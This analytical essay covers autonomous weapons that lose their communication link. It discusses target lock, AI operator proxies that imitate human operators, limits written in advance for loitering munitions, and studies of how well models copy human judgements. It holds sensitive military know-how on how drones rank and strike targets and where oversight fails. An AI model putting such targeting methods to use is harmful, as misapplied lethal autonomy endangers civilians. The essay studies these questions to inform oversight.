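On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

The 2023 edition seems to have still been the latest public version in early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or issued an update without releasing it. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the public learned of the change only when Bloomberg reviewed the document, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

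The White House memorandum does not mention lost communications or the selection of targets, so it neither restores the 2012 sentence nor rules it out. It does require military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, and robust, meaning that the system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. Jamming makes these requirements conflict, because a drone that keeps hunting when nobody can correct it is no longer under control, and making it break off sacrifices some performance. Having the drone finish an attack that a person has already marked and then return home is a reasonable compromise, but the memorandum leaves the Pentagon free to choose another.

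The targeting doctrine suggests that military planners may want weapons to have more freedom than this view allows. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and states that future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

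### What the limit costs

A drone that may only finish a marked attack can't act on anything it finds after the link fails. Suppose an operator marks a supply truck, jamming begins, and a rocket launcher then rolls out of a barn 50 metres away. She would switch to the launcher if she could see it, but the drone still destroys the truck. If the jamming had started a minute before she marked anything, the drone would have returned without attacking either vehicle.

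A group of targets can also scatter before the weapon reaches it. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could extend over 314 square kilometres. Other tanks may be in that area, and the drones have no obvious way to tell which ones belonged to the formation. Allowing the search would therefore mean allowing the drones to attack any tank they find there, although the commander chose only one formation.

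This restriction weakens defence most. A unit guarding a bridge against drones doesn't know beforehand which ones will come, and each needs a new decision within seconds. If jamming cuts off the operator, weapons limited to targets a person has already chosen can't defend the bridge against new drones.

Both editions of the American directive allow supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks without senior review, provided that they do not target people. In 2012 the weapon had to be located with the people it protected, so that, as Scharre explains, someone could walk over and shut it down. The 2023 edition dropped that requirement and also allows such weapons to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The department therefore loosened the limit for missions in which a lost link would matter most, since jamming can cut off an operator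 who supervises from another site but can't stop a soldier nearby from reaching a switch.

### When the target changes after the lock

A worse problem arises when the operator's choice was right but later becomes wrong. The army truck from the earlier example might stop outside the clinic, or its crew might climb out with their hands up. The duty of precaution covers the first case, and the law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. The operator might call off the strike immediately if she could see the scene and reach the drone.

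People who favour the limit can reply that artillery shells pose the same problem, and that the delay is usually short. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time a pedestrian walks about 30 metres and may enter the blast area. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 280 metres, so it may reach a stretch of road that was empty when the operator locked on. The operator can allow for some of this by not locking on to targets near a crossroads or a school.

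The reply weakens as the flight gets longer. Five minutes after the lock, an operator's judgement of a village street has little value. The comparison with a shell is also imperfect, because a drone, unlike a shell, can turn away. Armed forces that buy drones able to break off an attack will have to explain why they didn't use that ability once the link failed.

Simple rules would deal with part of the problem. The lock could expire after 30 seconds, or the drone could abort if its camera detected anyone within a set distance of the target. A distance rule would protect some civilians and some surrendering soldiers without telling them apart. But it would also protect soldiers who were still fighting, and an enemy who discovered the rule would keep people close to valuable vehicles. Armed forces could instead allow locks without a link only on equipment in places where civilians seldom go,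 such as the airfields in Operation Spiderweb. That would be safer but would rule out most of the targets that FPV drones attack.

### What a proxy would add

An operator proxy could monitor the scene between lock and impact, and call off the attack if it predicted that the operator would have done so. This would fill the gap that target lock leaves. It would also be compatible with the limit as long as the proxy could only stop attacks, because every strike would still begin with a person choosing a particular target.

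Such a proxy would also stop some strikes that the operator would have allowed. Suppose, for illustration, that drones lose their links during 100 locked attacks, and that in 4 of them the scene changes enough for an operator to call off the strike. A proxy that catches three of those four, and wrongly stops one in ten of the others, prevents three strikes the operator would have called off and about ten the operator would have let continue. Many commanders would accept that trade-off near a town but not on an empty road. Operators might also mark doubtful targets more readily if they expected the proxy to catch their mistakes, which would weaken the human judgement on which the arrangement depends.

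The proxy would also have to do better than the 30-second timer and the distance rule, which are cheaper and far easier to test. It would have an advantage when a fixed distance is a poor guide, such as when an ambulance pulls up behind a command vehicle. Feldman and colleagues have not shown that a proxy can learn to handle such cases.

They also want the proxy to do more than veto attacks, since taking over the operator's whole job would sometimes mean prompting one. With that authority, it could go after the launcher by the barn or keep defending the bridge, neither of which target lock can do. But the people responsible for the drone would then have to trust the machine's choice of target as well as its aim.

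## The view that people should set limits in advance and let the machine choose

Some defence officials and engineers would trust a machine to choose its own target if people decide before launch what it may attack, where and for how long. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon continues under the orders it already has, so it doesn't need a proxy trained on its operator. Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish military AI company Scaleout, explains the reasoning in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* (2026). He distinguishes operating without a connection, which is an engineering matter, from operating without human authority, which is a matter of policy, law and ethics. A drone that has lost its link may still have authority to continue a limited task.

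Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for rocket launchers along a road. The order might allow it to attack only launchers, within 500 metres of the road, between 2.00 and 2.40 pm, and never within 300 metres of a clinic or school on its map. If it has found nothing by 2.40, it flies home. Under this order, the drone could attack the launcher that rolled out of the barn after the jamming began, which a drone with target lock would not have attacked.

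Well-chosen limits also make up for some of the software's weaknesses. If the drone mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher and sees 200 civilian vehicles on a busy road, the chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. On a road closed to civilians, where it sees only 10, the chance is about 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, and the drone could do much worse in a district full of farm lorries that resemble launchers.

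### Commander's intent

Armies had to deal with lost contact long before drones, because messengers went missing and radios failed. One method they use is commander's intent, a short statement of why an operation is taking place and what the situation should be when it ends. Subordinates who are out of contact use it to decide what to do when their orders no longer fit. Suppose a company is ordered to hold a bridge so that a relief convoy can cross by noon. If the convoy uses a ford upstream instead, holding the bridge no longer helps it, and the company's commander can move to guard the ford without asking anyone.

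Limits rule out some attacks, whereas intent helps a subordinate choose among the rest and notice when none is worth making. A machine given limits but not the purpose would stay at the bridge. To give it something like intent, engineers have to express the purpose as quantities that software can compute, such as a ranking of targets, and decide beforehand how events should change the ranking.

### Synthesized Command and Control

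Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, propose a general scheme for setting limits in advance in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 essay in Breaking Defense. They argue that asking a person to approve the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and the person chooses from what remains. The objection also applies to target lock, since an operator can mark only the trucks that the drone's route has brought onto her screen. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore her choice but lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

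Annett and Giordano therefore want to build command authority into the software as constraints, weights and rules for adjusting control to the circumstances. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, and describe it with an idea from signal processing. Just as engineers can separate a sound into low and high notes, SYNTHComm separates a machine's activity, A(f), into parts that change slowly and parts that change fast, where f is the frequency of change. The slow parts include commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. The fast parts are reactions to local conditions. A weighting, W(f), sets how strongly each part comes through, and applying it to the activity produces the governed behaviour, S(f). If "applying" means multiplying, as in a sound engineer's equaliser, then

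S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Suppose the slow and fast parts of a drone's activity each have a strength of 10, and the commander weights them at 1 and 0.3. Their strengths in the governed behaviour are then 10 and 3, so the drone keeps searching the road and reacts less to each new thing it sees. The formula expresses the view that people can govern a machine by deciding how much its lasting orders count against its momentary reactions, without approving each action.

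An equaliser works because sound is a change in air pressure, which a microphone can measure. Annett and Giordano do not say what an engineer should measure in a drone to obtain A(f), or how a commander should work out W(f). Their essay also uses S(f) for two different things, the system's realised behaviour in the body text and "supervisory constraints" in the caption to the diagram.

The speed of a reaction is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Calling off a strike because an ambulance has just pulled up is a fast reaction to local conditions, so a weighting that damps fast reactions would damp this one too. SYNTHComm allows a weighting to strengthen fast reactions in some contexts. But the software would first have to recognise the ambulance and treat it as a reason to stop, and the formula does not show how it would do either.

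Annett and Giordano are now adding fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true. It would let people and machines share authority by degrees. But a drone can't partly attack, so someone still has to choose how much authority the drone needs before it may fire.

The essay reports no test of the scheme, and another account of SYNTHComm suggests that it was not designed for a complete loss of contact. That account, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the National Defense University's strategic studies institute (INSS), divides responsibility into three layers. System architects encode the basic logic, commanders define the mission and its ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact so that they can override or halt the system. Jamming cuts off the field supervisors, whose job Feldman and colleagues want to give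 to a proxy.

### What American policy requires

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues that under American policy humans already exercise control largely before launch. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive has never required a human in the loop, though officials often say there must be one. The phrase was deliberately left out of the text. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Horowitz takes to mean that someone must make an informed decision before force is used and remain accountable for it.

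In Horowitz's clearest example, fighters are in combat where communications do not work. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches a missile, which switches on its sensor, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers towards what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz regards the commander's authorisation and the operator's launch as the necessary human judgement, as they are for today's radar-guided missiles, because he sees the smarter sensor as the only difference.

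The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships since 1980, already works on the same principle. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic mode when threats arrive too fast for a person to handle. Horowitz says the US Navy has used it safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. However, the Phalanx defends against missiles and aircraft close to its ship, and its operator is on board and can switch it off.

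Horowitz is more cautious about fighting on land. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission, because it would meet varied circumstances and targets. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomous weapons easier to imagine in a "cleaner" environment, such as combat between aircraft or ships. A road with farm traffic and a clinic is not clean in this sense. The commander who sends a drone there can take responsibility for the decision to launch it, but has not seen the place where it will strike. After half an hour, what the commander knows about the road may be badly out of date.

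If Horowitz's reading is right, the directive allows a weapon to choose its own target after losing contact, subject to review, but a given weapon could still perform too poorly to pass that review. The directive also leaves open how much human judgement is "appropriate". Annett and Giordano complain that it gives no doctrine for putting human involvement into practice.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use, and warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. Commanders are therefore responsible for what a cut-off weapon does, but they lack detailed guidance on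 what limits to give it.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The mission statement focuses on building many affordable uncrewed systems and adapting them quickly. Officials also set a 4 December deadline for instructing the armed services on career fields in robotics. Those careers might one day include the AI operator whom Velte and Dant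 proposed, or specialists who write and check a weapon's limits.

### A strike in the snow

In January 2026 the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors tested a drone that chose its own target within limits set in advance. The drone carried Scaleout's software and belongs to the company's ALMA programme, which is developing a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, someone pressed a button to start the mission. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

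People had set the mission's parameters, and a pilot stood by to take control. Hellander told TechRadar that the software ran without connectivity in the company's public demonstration with Bofors, but Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a continuous connection. Both accounts can be true if the drone had a working link that its targeting software did not use. Neither mentions jamming, and with a working link, the pilot could have stepped in.

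Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a drone chooses its target. The company describes an arctic demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden (which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event), where the target types were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software gives each detected object a weighted score based on criteria that people can set for the mission, then passes the highest-scoring object to the navigation program. It keeps updating the scores during flight, so it can switch to a more important target without human approval.

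Suppose, for example, that planners value a launcher at 10 and a command vehicle at 6, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence in the identification. A launcher at 50 per cent confidence scores 5 and a command vehicle at 90 per cent scores 5.4, so the drone heads for the command vehicle. If a better view raises the software's confidence in the launcher to 80 per cent, the launcher scores 8 and the drone changes course. These weights are much easier to inspect than W(f), because a planner can calculate in advance which target the drone will choose. Scaleout mentions no term for nearby civilians, so a separate limit would have to protect them.

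The approach depends on the drone identifying vehicles correctly, and Scaleout acknowledges that its detector performs worse in arctic conditions and against camouflage and new kinds of target. A wrong label can also make the drone misjudge the target's position, because it has no depth sensor and estimates distance by comparing an object's size in the image with the known size of that type of object. If it mistakes a van 3 metres tall for a launcher 4 metres tall, it will overestimate the distance by a third. With correct labels, combining many frames at Karlskoga brought the estimated position to within 1 or 2 metres of the target.

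The January strike shows that a drone can rank targets and attack one using only its onboard computer. One success is little evidence of reliability, because even a system that succeeded in only one of every 20 missions would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a single demonstration. The reports also do not include how often the software mistook harmless vehicles for targets, which is the figure a commander would most need when choosing the area and time.

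Scaleout did cut a link in a later test with the Swedish Air Force, but the test used a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala and included nothing that could attack. While offline, the computer kept detecting objects at full speed and stored the results. When the connection returned, it sent them, starting with the most urgent.

### Flying around the enemy's transmitters

In July 2026 the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI reported a flight in which uncrewed aircraft detected and analysed electromagnetic threats on a live test range and shared the data through a system called DiSCO (L3Harris, 2026). Shield AI's Hivemind software, aboard an L3Harris drone called Green Wolf, then guided the aircraft that followed onto a safe route, all without human intervention. The companies had tried the combination in simulation in February.

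This flight came closer to electronic warfare than the Swedish strike did, but it tested a different kind of decision. A drone that misjudges a transmitter may take an unnecessary detour or fly into danger, while misjudging a vehicle may kill the people inside. L3Harris reports no strike or loss of communications, and the drones had to exchange data to reroute. The flight supports letting machines choose a route within limits, but neither it nor the ALMA strike shows a machine making a lethal choice under real jamming.

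### Written limits and learned imitation

A military lawyer can read a rule against attacks within 300 metres of a clinic and object before launch. Testers can place a dummy target 290 metres from a clinic and check whether the drone attacks it, and after a strike investigators can compare the flight record with the order. An operator proxy's learned rules are spread over a very large number of numerical settings, so people can't read them and have to infer them from its behaviour. If its training exercises near clinics all took place under cloud, it might have learned to hold back in cloudy weather rather than near clinics, and nobody would find out until it operated near a clinic in sunshine.

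Written limits are also quicker to change than a trained proxy. If a commander tightens the rules of engagement overnight, a planner can widen the distance around clinics from 300 to 500 metres by morning. A proxy trained under the old rules will keep imitating decisions that are now forbidden until it has learned from enough new examples. Feldman and colleagues want the proxy to keep learning during operations, but Hellander warns in TechRadar that uncontrolled retraining mid-mission makes it very hard to be sure what a system will do. In Scaleout's approach, engineers retrain a model on the ground, test it against a benchmark, and may also run it in shadow mode beside the current model before an operator approves it.

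Some limits, however, are less transparent than they look. "Attack only launchers" is easy to understand, but the drone applies it with a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. The same problem arises when an AI model interprets limits written in ordinary language. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a demonstration by the American startup Scout AI in which a large model turned a typed command into a plan and delegated it to smaller models on a vehicle and several drones. One of the drones blew up an empty truck. A lawyer could have read the command but could not have predicted every step the models would derive from it.

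Limits on area can fail under jamming, because a drone has to know its position to obey them. If the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the command link, the drone may drift out of its permitted area without detecting it. If its position error grows by 2 per cent of the distance it flies, after 20 kilometres it could be 400 metres from where it calculates it is. A planner who wants to keep it 300 metres from a clinic would then have to draw the boundary 700 metres away. Time limits are more reliable under jamming, since the drone needs only a clock to obey them.

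The greatest weakness of written limits is that their writers can't foresee everything. A cautious designer can forbid whatever the order does not expressly allow, which helps when the software detects something unusual but not when an unforeseen case looks ordinary. If doctors opened a temporary clinic in a barn on the morning of a flight, a launcher parked beside it would still meet every condition in the order, because the map shows only a barn. More rules would catch some of these cases, but ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and no staff officer will consider each one beforehand.

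An experienced operator might notice people carrying stretchers into the barn and hold back without consulting any rule. She may also have tacit skill, meaning she recognises a situation reliably but can't fully explain how. She might tell a column of refugees from a military convoy by the spacing of the cars but struggle to write that down as a limit. Imitation learning could pick up the pattern from her decisions if the proxy receives the same images and sees enough examples. This potential to learn tacit skill is the best argument for a proxy over written limits.

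Designers could also combine limits set in advance with a learned proxy. Feldman and colleagues already include a rule-based failsafe. Armed forces could go further by fixing the permitted targets, area and time in a written order and giving the proxy only a veto, such as one over target lock. The weapon could then do only what the order allowed, even if the proxy had learned to make bad decisions.

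## How closely a model can copy an operator's decisions

A proxy's veto protects people near a target only if the proxy stops the attacks that its operator would have stopped. That depends first on how well a model can predict a person's decisions in familiar conditions, with the link working. Psychologists have built such models for decades, and many match people's judgments closely. But in most of these tests, people judged short lists of facts rather than a live picture of a road.

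### What the training rewards

Imitation learning starts from a record of situations, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the decision a person made in each, a₁, a₂ and so on. The model has adjustable settings, written θ, and gives each possible decision a probability. Training looks for the settings that make the recorded decisions most likely:

θ* = arg max_θ Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gives to what the person did in situation i. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and is largest at the same model settings.

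Suppose the battlefield AI has prepared ten attacks that look alike to the model, all on vehicles near buildings, and the operator stopped seven and allowed three. If the model assigns probability q to stopping each attack, the probability it assigns to her ten decisions is q⁷ × (1 − q)³. That is 0.00098 when q is 0.5, 0.0022 when q is 0.7 and 0.00048 when q is 0.9. Training settles on the value that makes her decisions most probable, which is 0.7, the rate at which she stopped attacks.

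The proxy still has to turn a 0.7 probability that the operator would stop an attack into an action. If it always takes the likelier option, it stops every such attack and agrees with her 70 per cent of the time. If it instead stops attacks at random with a probability of 0.7, it stops them as often as she does but agrees with her in only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of cases.

This objective also doesn't account for the consequences of errors. The penalty for failing to predict a stop beside a clinic is no larger than for one in an empty field. Designers can give some examples extra weight, but they can't get the weights from the record of the operator's decisions.

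A model that smooths out the three attacks she allowed will do better than she does if they were slips, but worse if they reflected something she knew.

### Why a copy can beat the original

Policy capturing means fitting a statistical model to an expert's past judgements so that it predicts the next ones. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, gives the usual form, a weighted sum:

Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

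Y′ is the expert's judgement, each X is a cue the expert uses, and each b is the weight the expert seems to give it. For a drone operator, the cues might include a vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest clinic.

Judgmental bootstrapping means using such a model's predictions in place of the expert's. Armstrong reviewed 11 comparisons from fields such as psychology, hiring and finance. The models were more accurate than the experts in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In one of the eight, 98 graduate students forecast the marks of people entering graduate school, and the model of each student was more accurate than that student.

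The models win because they are consistent. A person who is tired or distracted weighs the same cues differently from one case to the next, whereas a model applies the person's average rule every time. If the person's departures from that rule are pure noise, then

r(expert, truth) = r(model, truth) × r(expert, model)

where r is a correlation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. In an artificial task that Armstrong describes, people learned to judge the "worth" of ellipses from their size, shape and colour. Their judgements correlated at 0.84 with the true values, and the models of them at 0.89. The formula gives that gap if the people's correlation with their own models was about 0.94.

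The advantage shrinks or disappears when the departures carry information. Armstrong borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl: a bettor who sees that a racehorse has a broken leg will ignore its past form, but a model with no entry for the horse's health will still use it. The telephone call about farm machinery in the invented mission was a cue of this kind. Armstrong wrote that no researcher had found the problem to be serious. Unlike forecasters of students' marks, though, weapon operators face an enemy with good reason to create situations that a model's cues don't cover.

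A model also copies its expert's consistent mistakes. Armstrong's review found one case in which models predicted less accurately than the experts they copied, who were Israeli military interviewers predicting how well conscripts would do. The interviewers' predictions correlated at 0.230 with later disciplinary records, and the models' at 0.216. The interviewers favoured independent conscripts, although independence has no obvious connection with discipline, and the models applied that preference every time. In a much older case, a model closely matched experts who rated ears of corn to predict the harvest, but it predicted the harvest badly because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

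Armstrong expects a model trained on records of outcomes, where they exist, to be more accurate than a copy of an expert. Such records are scarce in weapon supervision. Sometimes nobody establishes who was in a vehicle that was struck, and nobody learns what a cancelled strike would have done. This scarcity gives armed forces a reason to copy operators, but it also makes it hard to tell which operators are worth copying.

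### Cognitive Shadow

The working tool most similar to the proxy's passive level comes from the defence company Thales and Université Laval in Quebec. *Cognitive shadow* (Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury, 2013) described a tool that monitors a situation, predicts what its user would normally decide and warns the user if their actual decision differs. Later versions train seven kinds of model side by side, including decision trees and neural networks, then use the best one or combine several. The tool keeps learning as the user makes decisions.

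A model that copies people's decisions can be more accurate than the people themselves, which is known as the bootstrapping effect. In *Capturing Non-linear Judgment Policies Using Decision Tree Models of Classification Behavior* (Vallières, Lafond and colleagues, 2015), people classified contacts in a simulated naval air-defence task. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted their choices better than a weighted sum did. The trees also classified the contacts more accurately than the people they copied. *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* (Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues, 2015) likewise found the copied rules more reliable than the people.

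In a 2023 NATO paper, Cognitive Shadow learned to sort drones into four threat levels from 716 synthetic cases. A decision tree scored 100 per cent, while naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as separate evidence, scored 65.78 per cent.

The perfect score may mean only that the tree recovered a simple rule used to label the cases. Suppose the rule was that a drone is dangerous if it flies low by day or high by night. If all four combinations are equally common, neither height nor time of day alone helps predict danger, so naive Bayes can only guess. The tree can check the time of day and then the height, and so gets every case right. Labels based on a short list of thresholds would produce the same pattern of scores as in the NATO paper, with one method perfect and another poor.

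Human decisions are rarely this consistent. In a study of bankruptcy predictions that Armstrong cites, experts who saw the same company twice gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time. If slips are random and equally likely in every case, those experts departed from their own usual answer about 6 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model of their habits would then match only 94 per cent of their new decisions. Michigan Tech's *Husky's Research Helps Navy AI Systems Make Better Choices* (2025) describes a student project at the US Naval Research Laboratory that examines whether people apply the same judgement policy each time. Anyone building a proxy would need to measure how consistent its operators are, because that limits how well the proxy can predict them.

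### Tests with pilots

Cognitive Shadow's tests with experienced pilots are more informative about copying experts. An airliner that comes in too fast or off course is on an unstable approach, and its pilot must choose between landing and going around (climbing away to try again). Marois, Lafond and colleagues (2023) showed pilots simulated cases and trained models on their choices in *Policy Capturing to Support Pilot Decision-Making*. Models of individual pilots were about 89 per cent accurate, and a group model reached 100 per cent.

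Salvan, Marois and colleagues (2022), in *Pilots’ decision-making during unstabilized approaches*, trained a group model on 50 decisions from each of four pilots and tested it on 30 further cases. They treated the majority's choice as correct and used the model's own prediction to break the one tie. The model was right in 29 cases, or 96.67 per cent. But the correct answer was to land in 27 of the 30, so a program that always answered "land" would have scored 90 per cent. The model predicted two of the three go-arounds (aborted landings). For a proxy, the equivalent of a go-around is stopping an attack, and three examples are far too few to measure how reliably a model predicts go-arounds.

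A more realistic test produced an even higher score. In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues put four pilots in a flight simulator and collected 63 usable decisions. The best of seven models scored 99.8 per cent, and naive Bayes scored 58.7 per cent. The researchers warn that a model may have overfitted, or learned the quirks of a small dataset, and they had no untouched data to check this.

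The study's design gives two more reasons for doubt. The researchers asked the pilots to fly each approach towards a chosen result, a landing or a go-around, so the models may partly have been detecting which instruction the pilot had been given. A pilot who continued at 1,000 feet also had to decide again at 500 feet whether to continue, so when the researchers held back one decision for testing, the training data could still contain another from the same approach.

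Cognitive Shadow reportedly reduces human error by 4 to 36 per cent. Two of the studies cited for that range measured people who made the final decision after receiving the tool's advice. In Salvan and colleagues' test, an error meant disagreeing with the majority of the four pilots, though the majority could have been wrong. The pilots' median agreement with the majority rose from 86.67 to 90 per cent after the tool warned them of mismatches. That is a gain of about 3 percentage points, or a quarter fewer errors, so a percentage in that range is hard to interpret without the baseline error rate.

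The other study, *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020), tested two ways of giving advice during simulated aircraft threat evaluation. People became more accurate when the tool warned them that their decision differed from its prediction, but not when it recommended a decision in advance. The improvement lasted after the researchers removed the tool without notice, although jamming would instead leave the tool working without the person. The results support having a proxy warn its operators while the link works, and suggest that they need not become dependent on it.

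### Similar totals, different decisions

The US Navy needed a model of the people who operate its MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone. For safety tests, engineers wanted to simulate far more encounters with other aircraft than real operators could sit through. Vandrovec, Lutz and colleagues recorded operators in a realistic simulator, tracking their eyes and transcribing what they said aloud (*Modeling Operator Performance through Task-Oriented Machine Learning*, 2017). They divided the job into six tasks, such as noticing an aircraft, judging whether it posed a threat and choosing a manoeuvre, and modelled each separately.

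The model's overall results were close to the operators'. By one measure of safe distance, it let another aircraft come too close in 38 per cent of encounters, compared with 42 per cent for the operators. By two other measures, the rates were the same. The operators' figures come from only 65 trials, so chance could have moved the 42 per cent by about 12 points either way. The team had also adjusted some settings by hand to bring the model's overall behaviour closer to the operators', which accounts for some of the match.

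Individual judgements matched much less well. Across 11 kinds of encounter, an early version of the model differed from the operators by between 8 and 86 per cent in how often it classed another aircraft as a threat. The samples were small, and Vandrovec and colleagues concluded that both the model and their method of checking it needed work. They then switched to comparing overall results, and did not report a comparison of individual judgements for the finished model.

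Overall rates help estimate how safe a drone will be across thousands of flights, but a proxy has to make the right decision about each attack. Suppose an operator and a proxy each stop 40 of the same 100 attacks. If the proxy stops none of the attacks the operator stops, their rates match but they disagree about 80 attacks.

The trials also produced only seven near misses, too few to train on, so the engineers used experts' rules for judging threats instead. In the most dangerous encounters, the Navy's model therefore relied more on written rules than on learned imitation. Builders of a proxy will probably face the same shortage, because skilled operators will leave few examples of attacks that nearly went badly wrong.

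### What a perfect copy would miss

A maritime study offers a way to estimate what a model would get wrong even if engineers overcame all these problems and copied their operators exactly. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), participants classified simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They worked without Cognitive Shadow because the researchers wanted a baseline before adding it in later phases.

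Each scenario lasted 12 minutes and contained 30 vessels, each with seven features that could look suspicious. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking them. The 35 participants, most of them students, scored 80.8 per cent on average. This is slightly higher than the average for the whole group, because the researchers had excluded four people with unusually low scores.

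| Scenario | Suspect vessels correctly identified | Suspect vessels missed, per 100 | "Suspect" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 72.7% | 27 | 89.7% |
| Damaged sensors | 71.4% | 29 | 95.2% |
| Blockade | 59.6% | 40 | 95.6% |
| Search and rescue | 74.8% | 25 | 93.2% |

A perfect copy of these participants would miss 40 of every 100 suspect vessels in the blockade scenario. It would label most of those "uncertain", because the participants rarely mistook a suspect vessel for a friendly one. The vessels it did label suspect would usually be suspect, so a weapon that attacked only those would make few wrongful attacks but let many threats past. That bias is reasonable for a drone hunting near a town but poor for a gun defending a bridge. Trained crews under fire might have the opposite bias, and a proxy would copy that too.

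Bootstrapping would remove some random errors, but not the participants' habit of choosing the less threatening label. Copying anyone would also be pointless in this task, because a short program could count the suspicious features and classify every vessel correctly. Imitation is useful only where nobody can write such a rule, and in those cases testers have no answer key for finding the copy's mistakes.

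Experts also have bad habits. In *Investigating Pilot's Decision Making When Facing an Unstabilized Approach*, Reynal, Rister and colleagues (2017) had ten commercial pilots fly an unstable approach to Hamburg in a Boeing 737 simulator, and five wrongly continued to land. A faithful copy of any of those five would have made the same mistake. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human*, the marketing professor Blake McShane says that imitating people seems desirable until the AI imitates their errors.

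### Whose judgement to copy

Experts often disagree, even when choosing between two options. Salvan and colleagues' four pilots had an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Armstrong advises building separate models of at least five experts, preferably ones who differ, and then combining the models' forecasts or taking the median weights. He also recommends choosing the experts with the best results, but that requires a record of who was right.

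Combining models of several experts makes a proxy more consistent, but it can discard what only one of them would notice. If one operator in five would spot the stretchers outside a barn, a majority vote among five models would overrule that operator's model, losing the contribution for which Feldman and colleagues want diverse operators. A designer could instead let any single model stop an attack, but if each one independently stops 5 per cent of acceptable attacks, together they will stop about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵).

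Experts' stated rules can also differ from their behaviour. Salvan and colleagues used a rule from interviews with expert pilots to prepare a balanced set of landings and go-arounds, but in the test the majority landed 90 per cent of the time. Before turning to machine learning, the Navy team modelled Triton operators with if-then rules that the operators had endorsed, but the simulations made the drone look safer than it was.

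Operators may also depart from the rules. If they routinely cut a required check short when busy, a proxy trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. Armed forces could train the proxy only on decisions that reviewers have approved, but it would then copy the reviewers as well as the operators.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to deal with disagreement by making the differences explicit. Its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, concerns decisions that have no agreed right answer, starting with battlefield triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024) addressed that problem with 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of decision-makers, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that what patients deserve should affect who gets treated first. It used written instructions to steer language models towards particular attributes,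 and showed that the models' choices could reflect those attributes.

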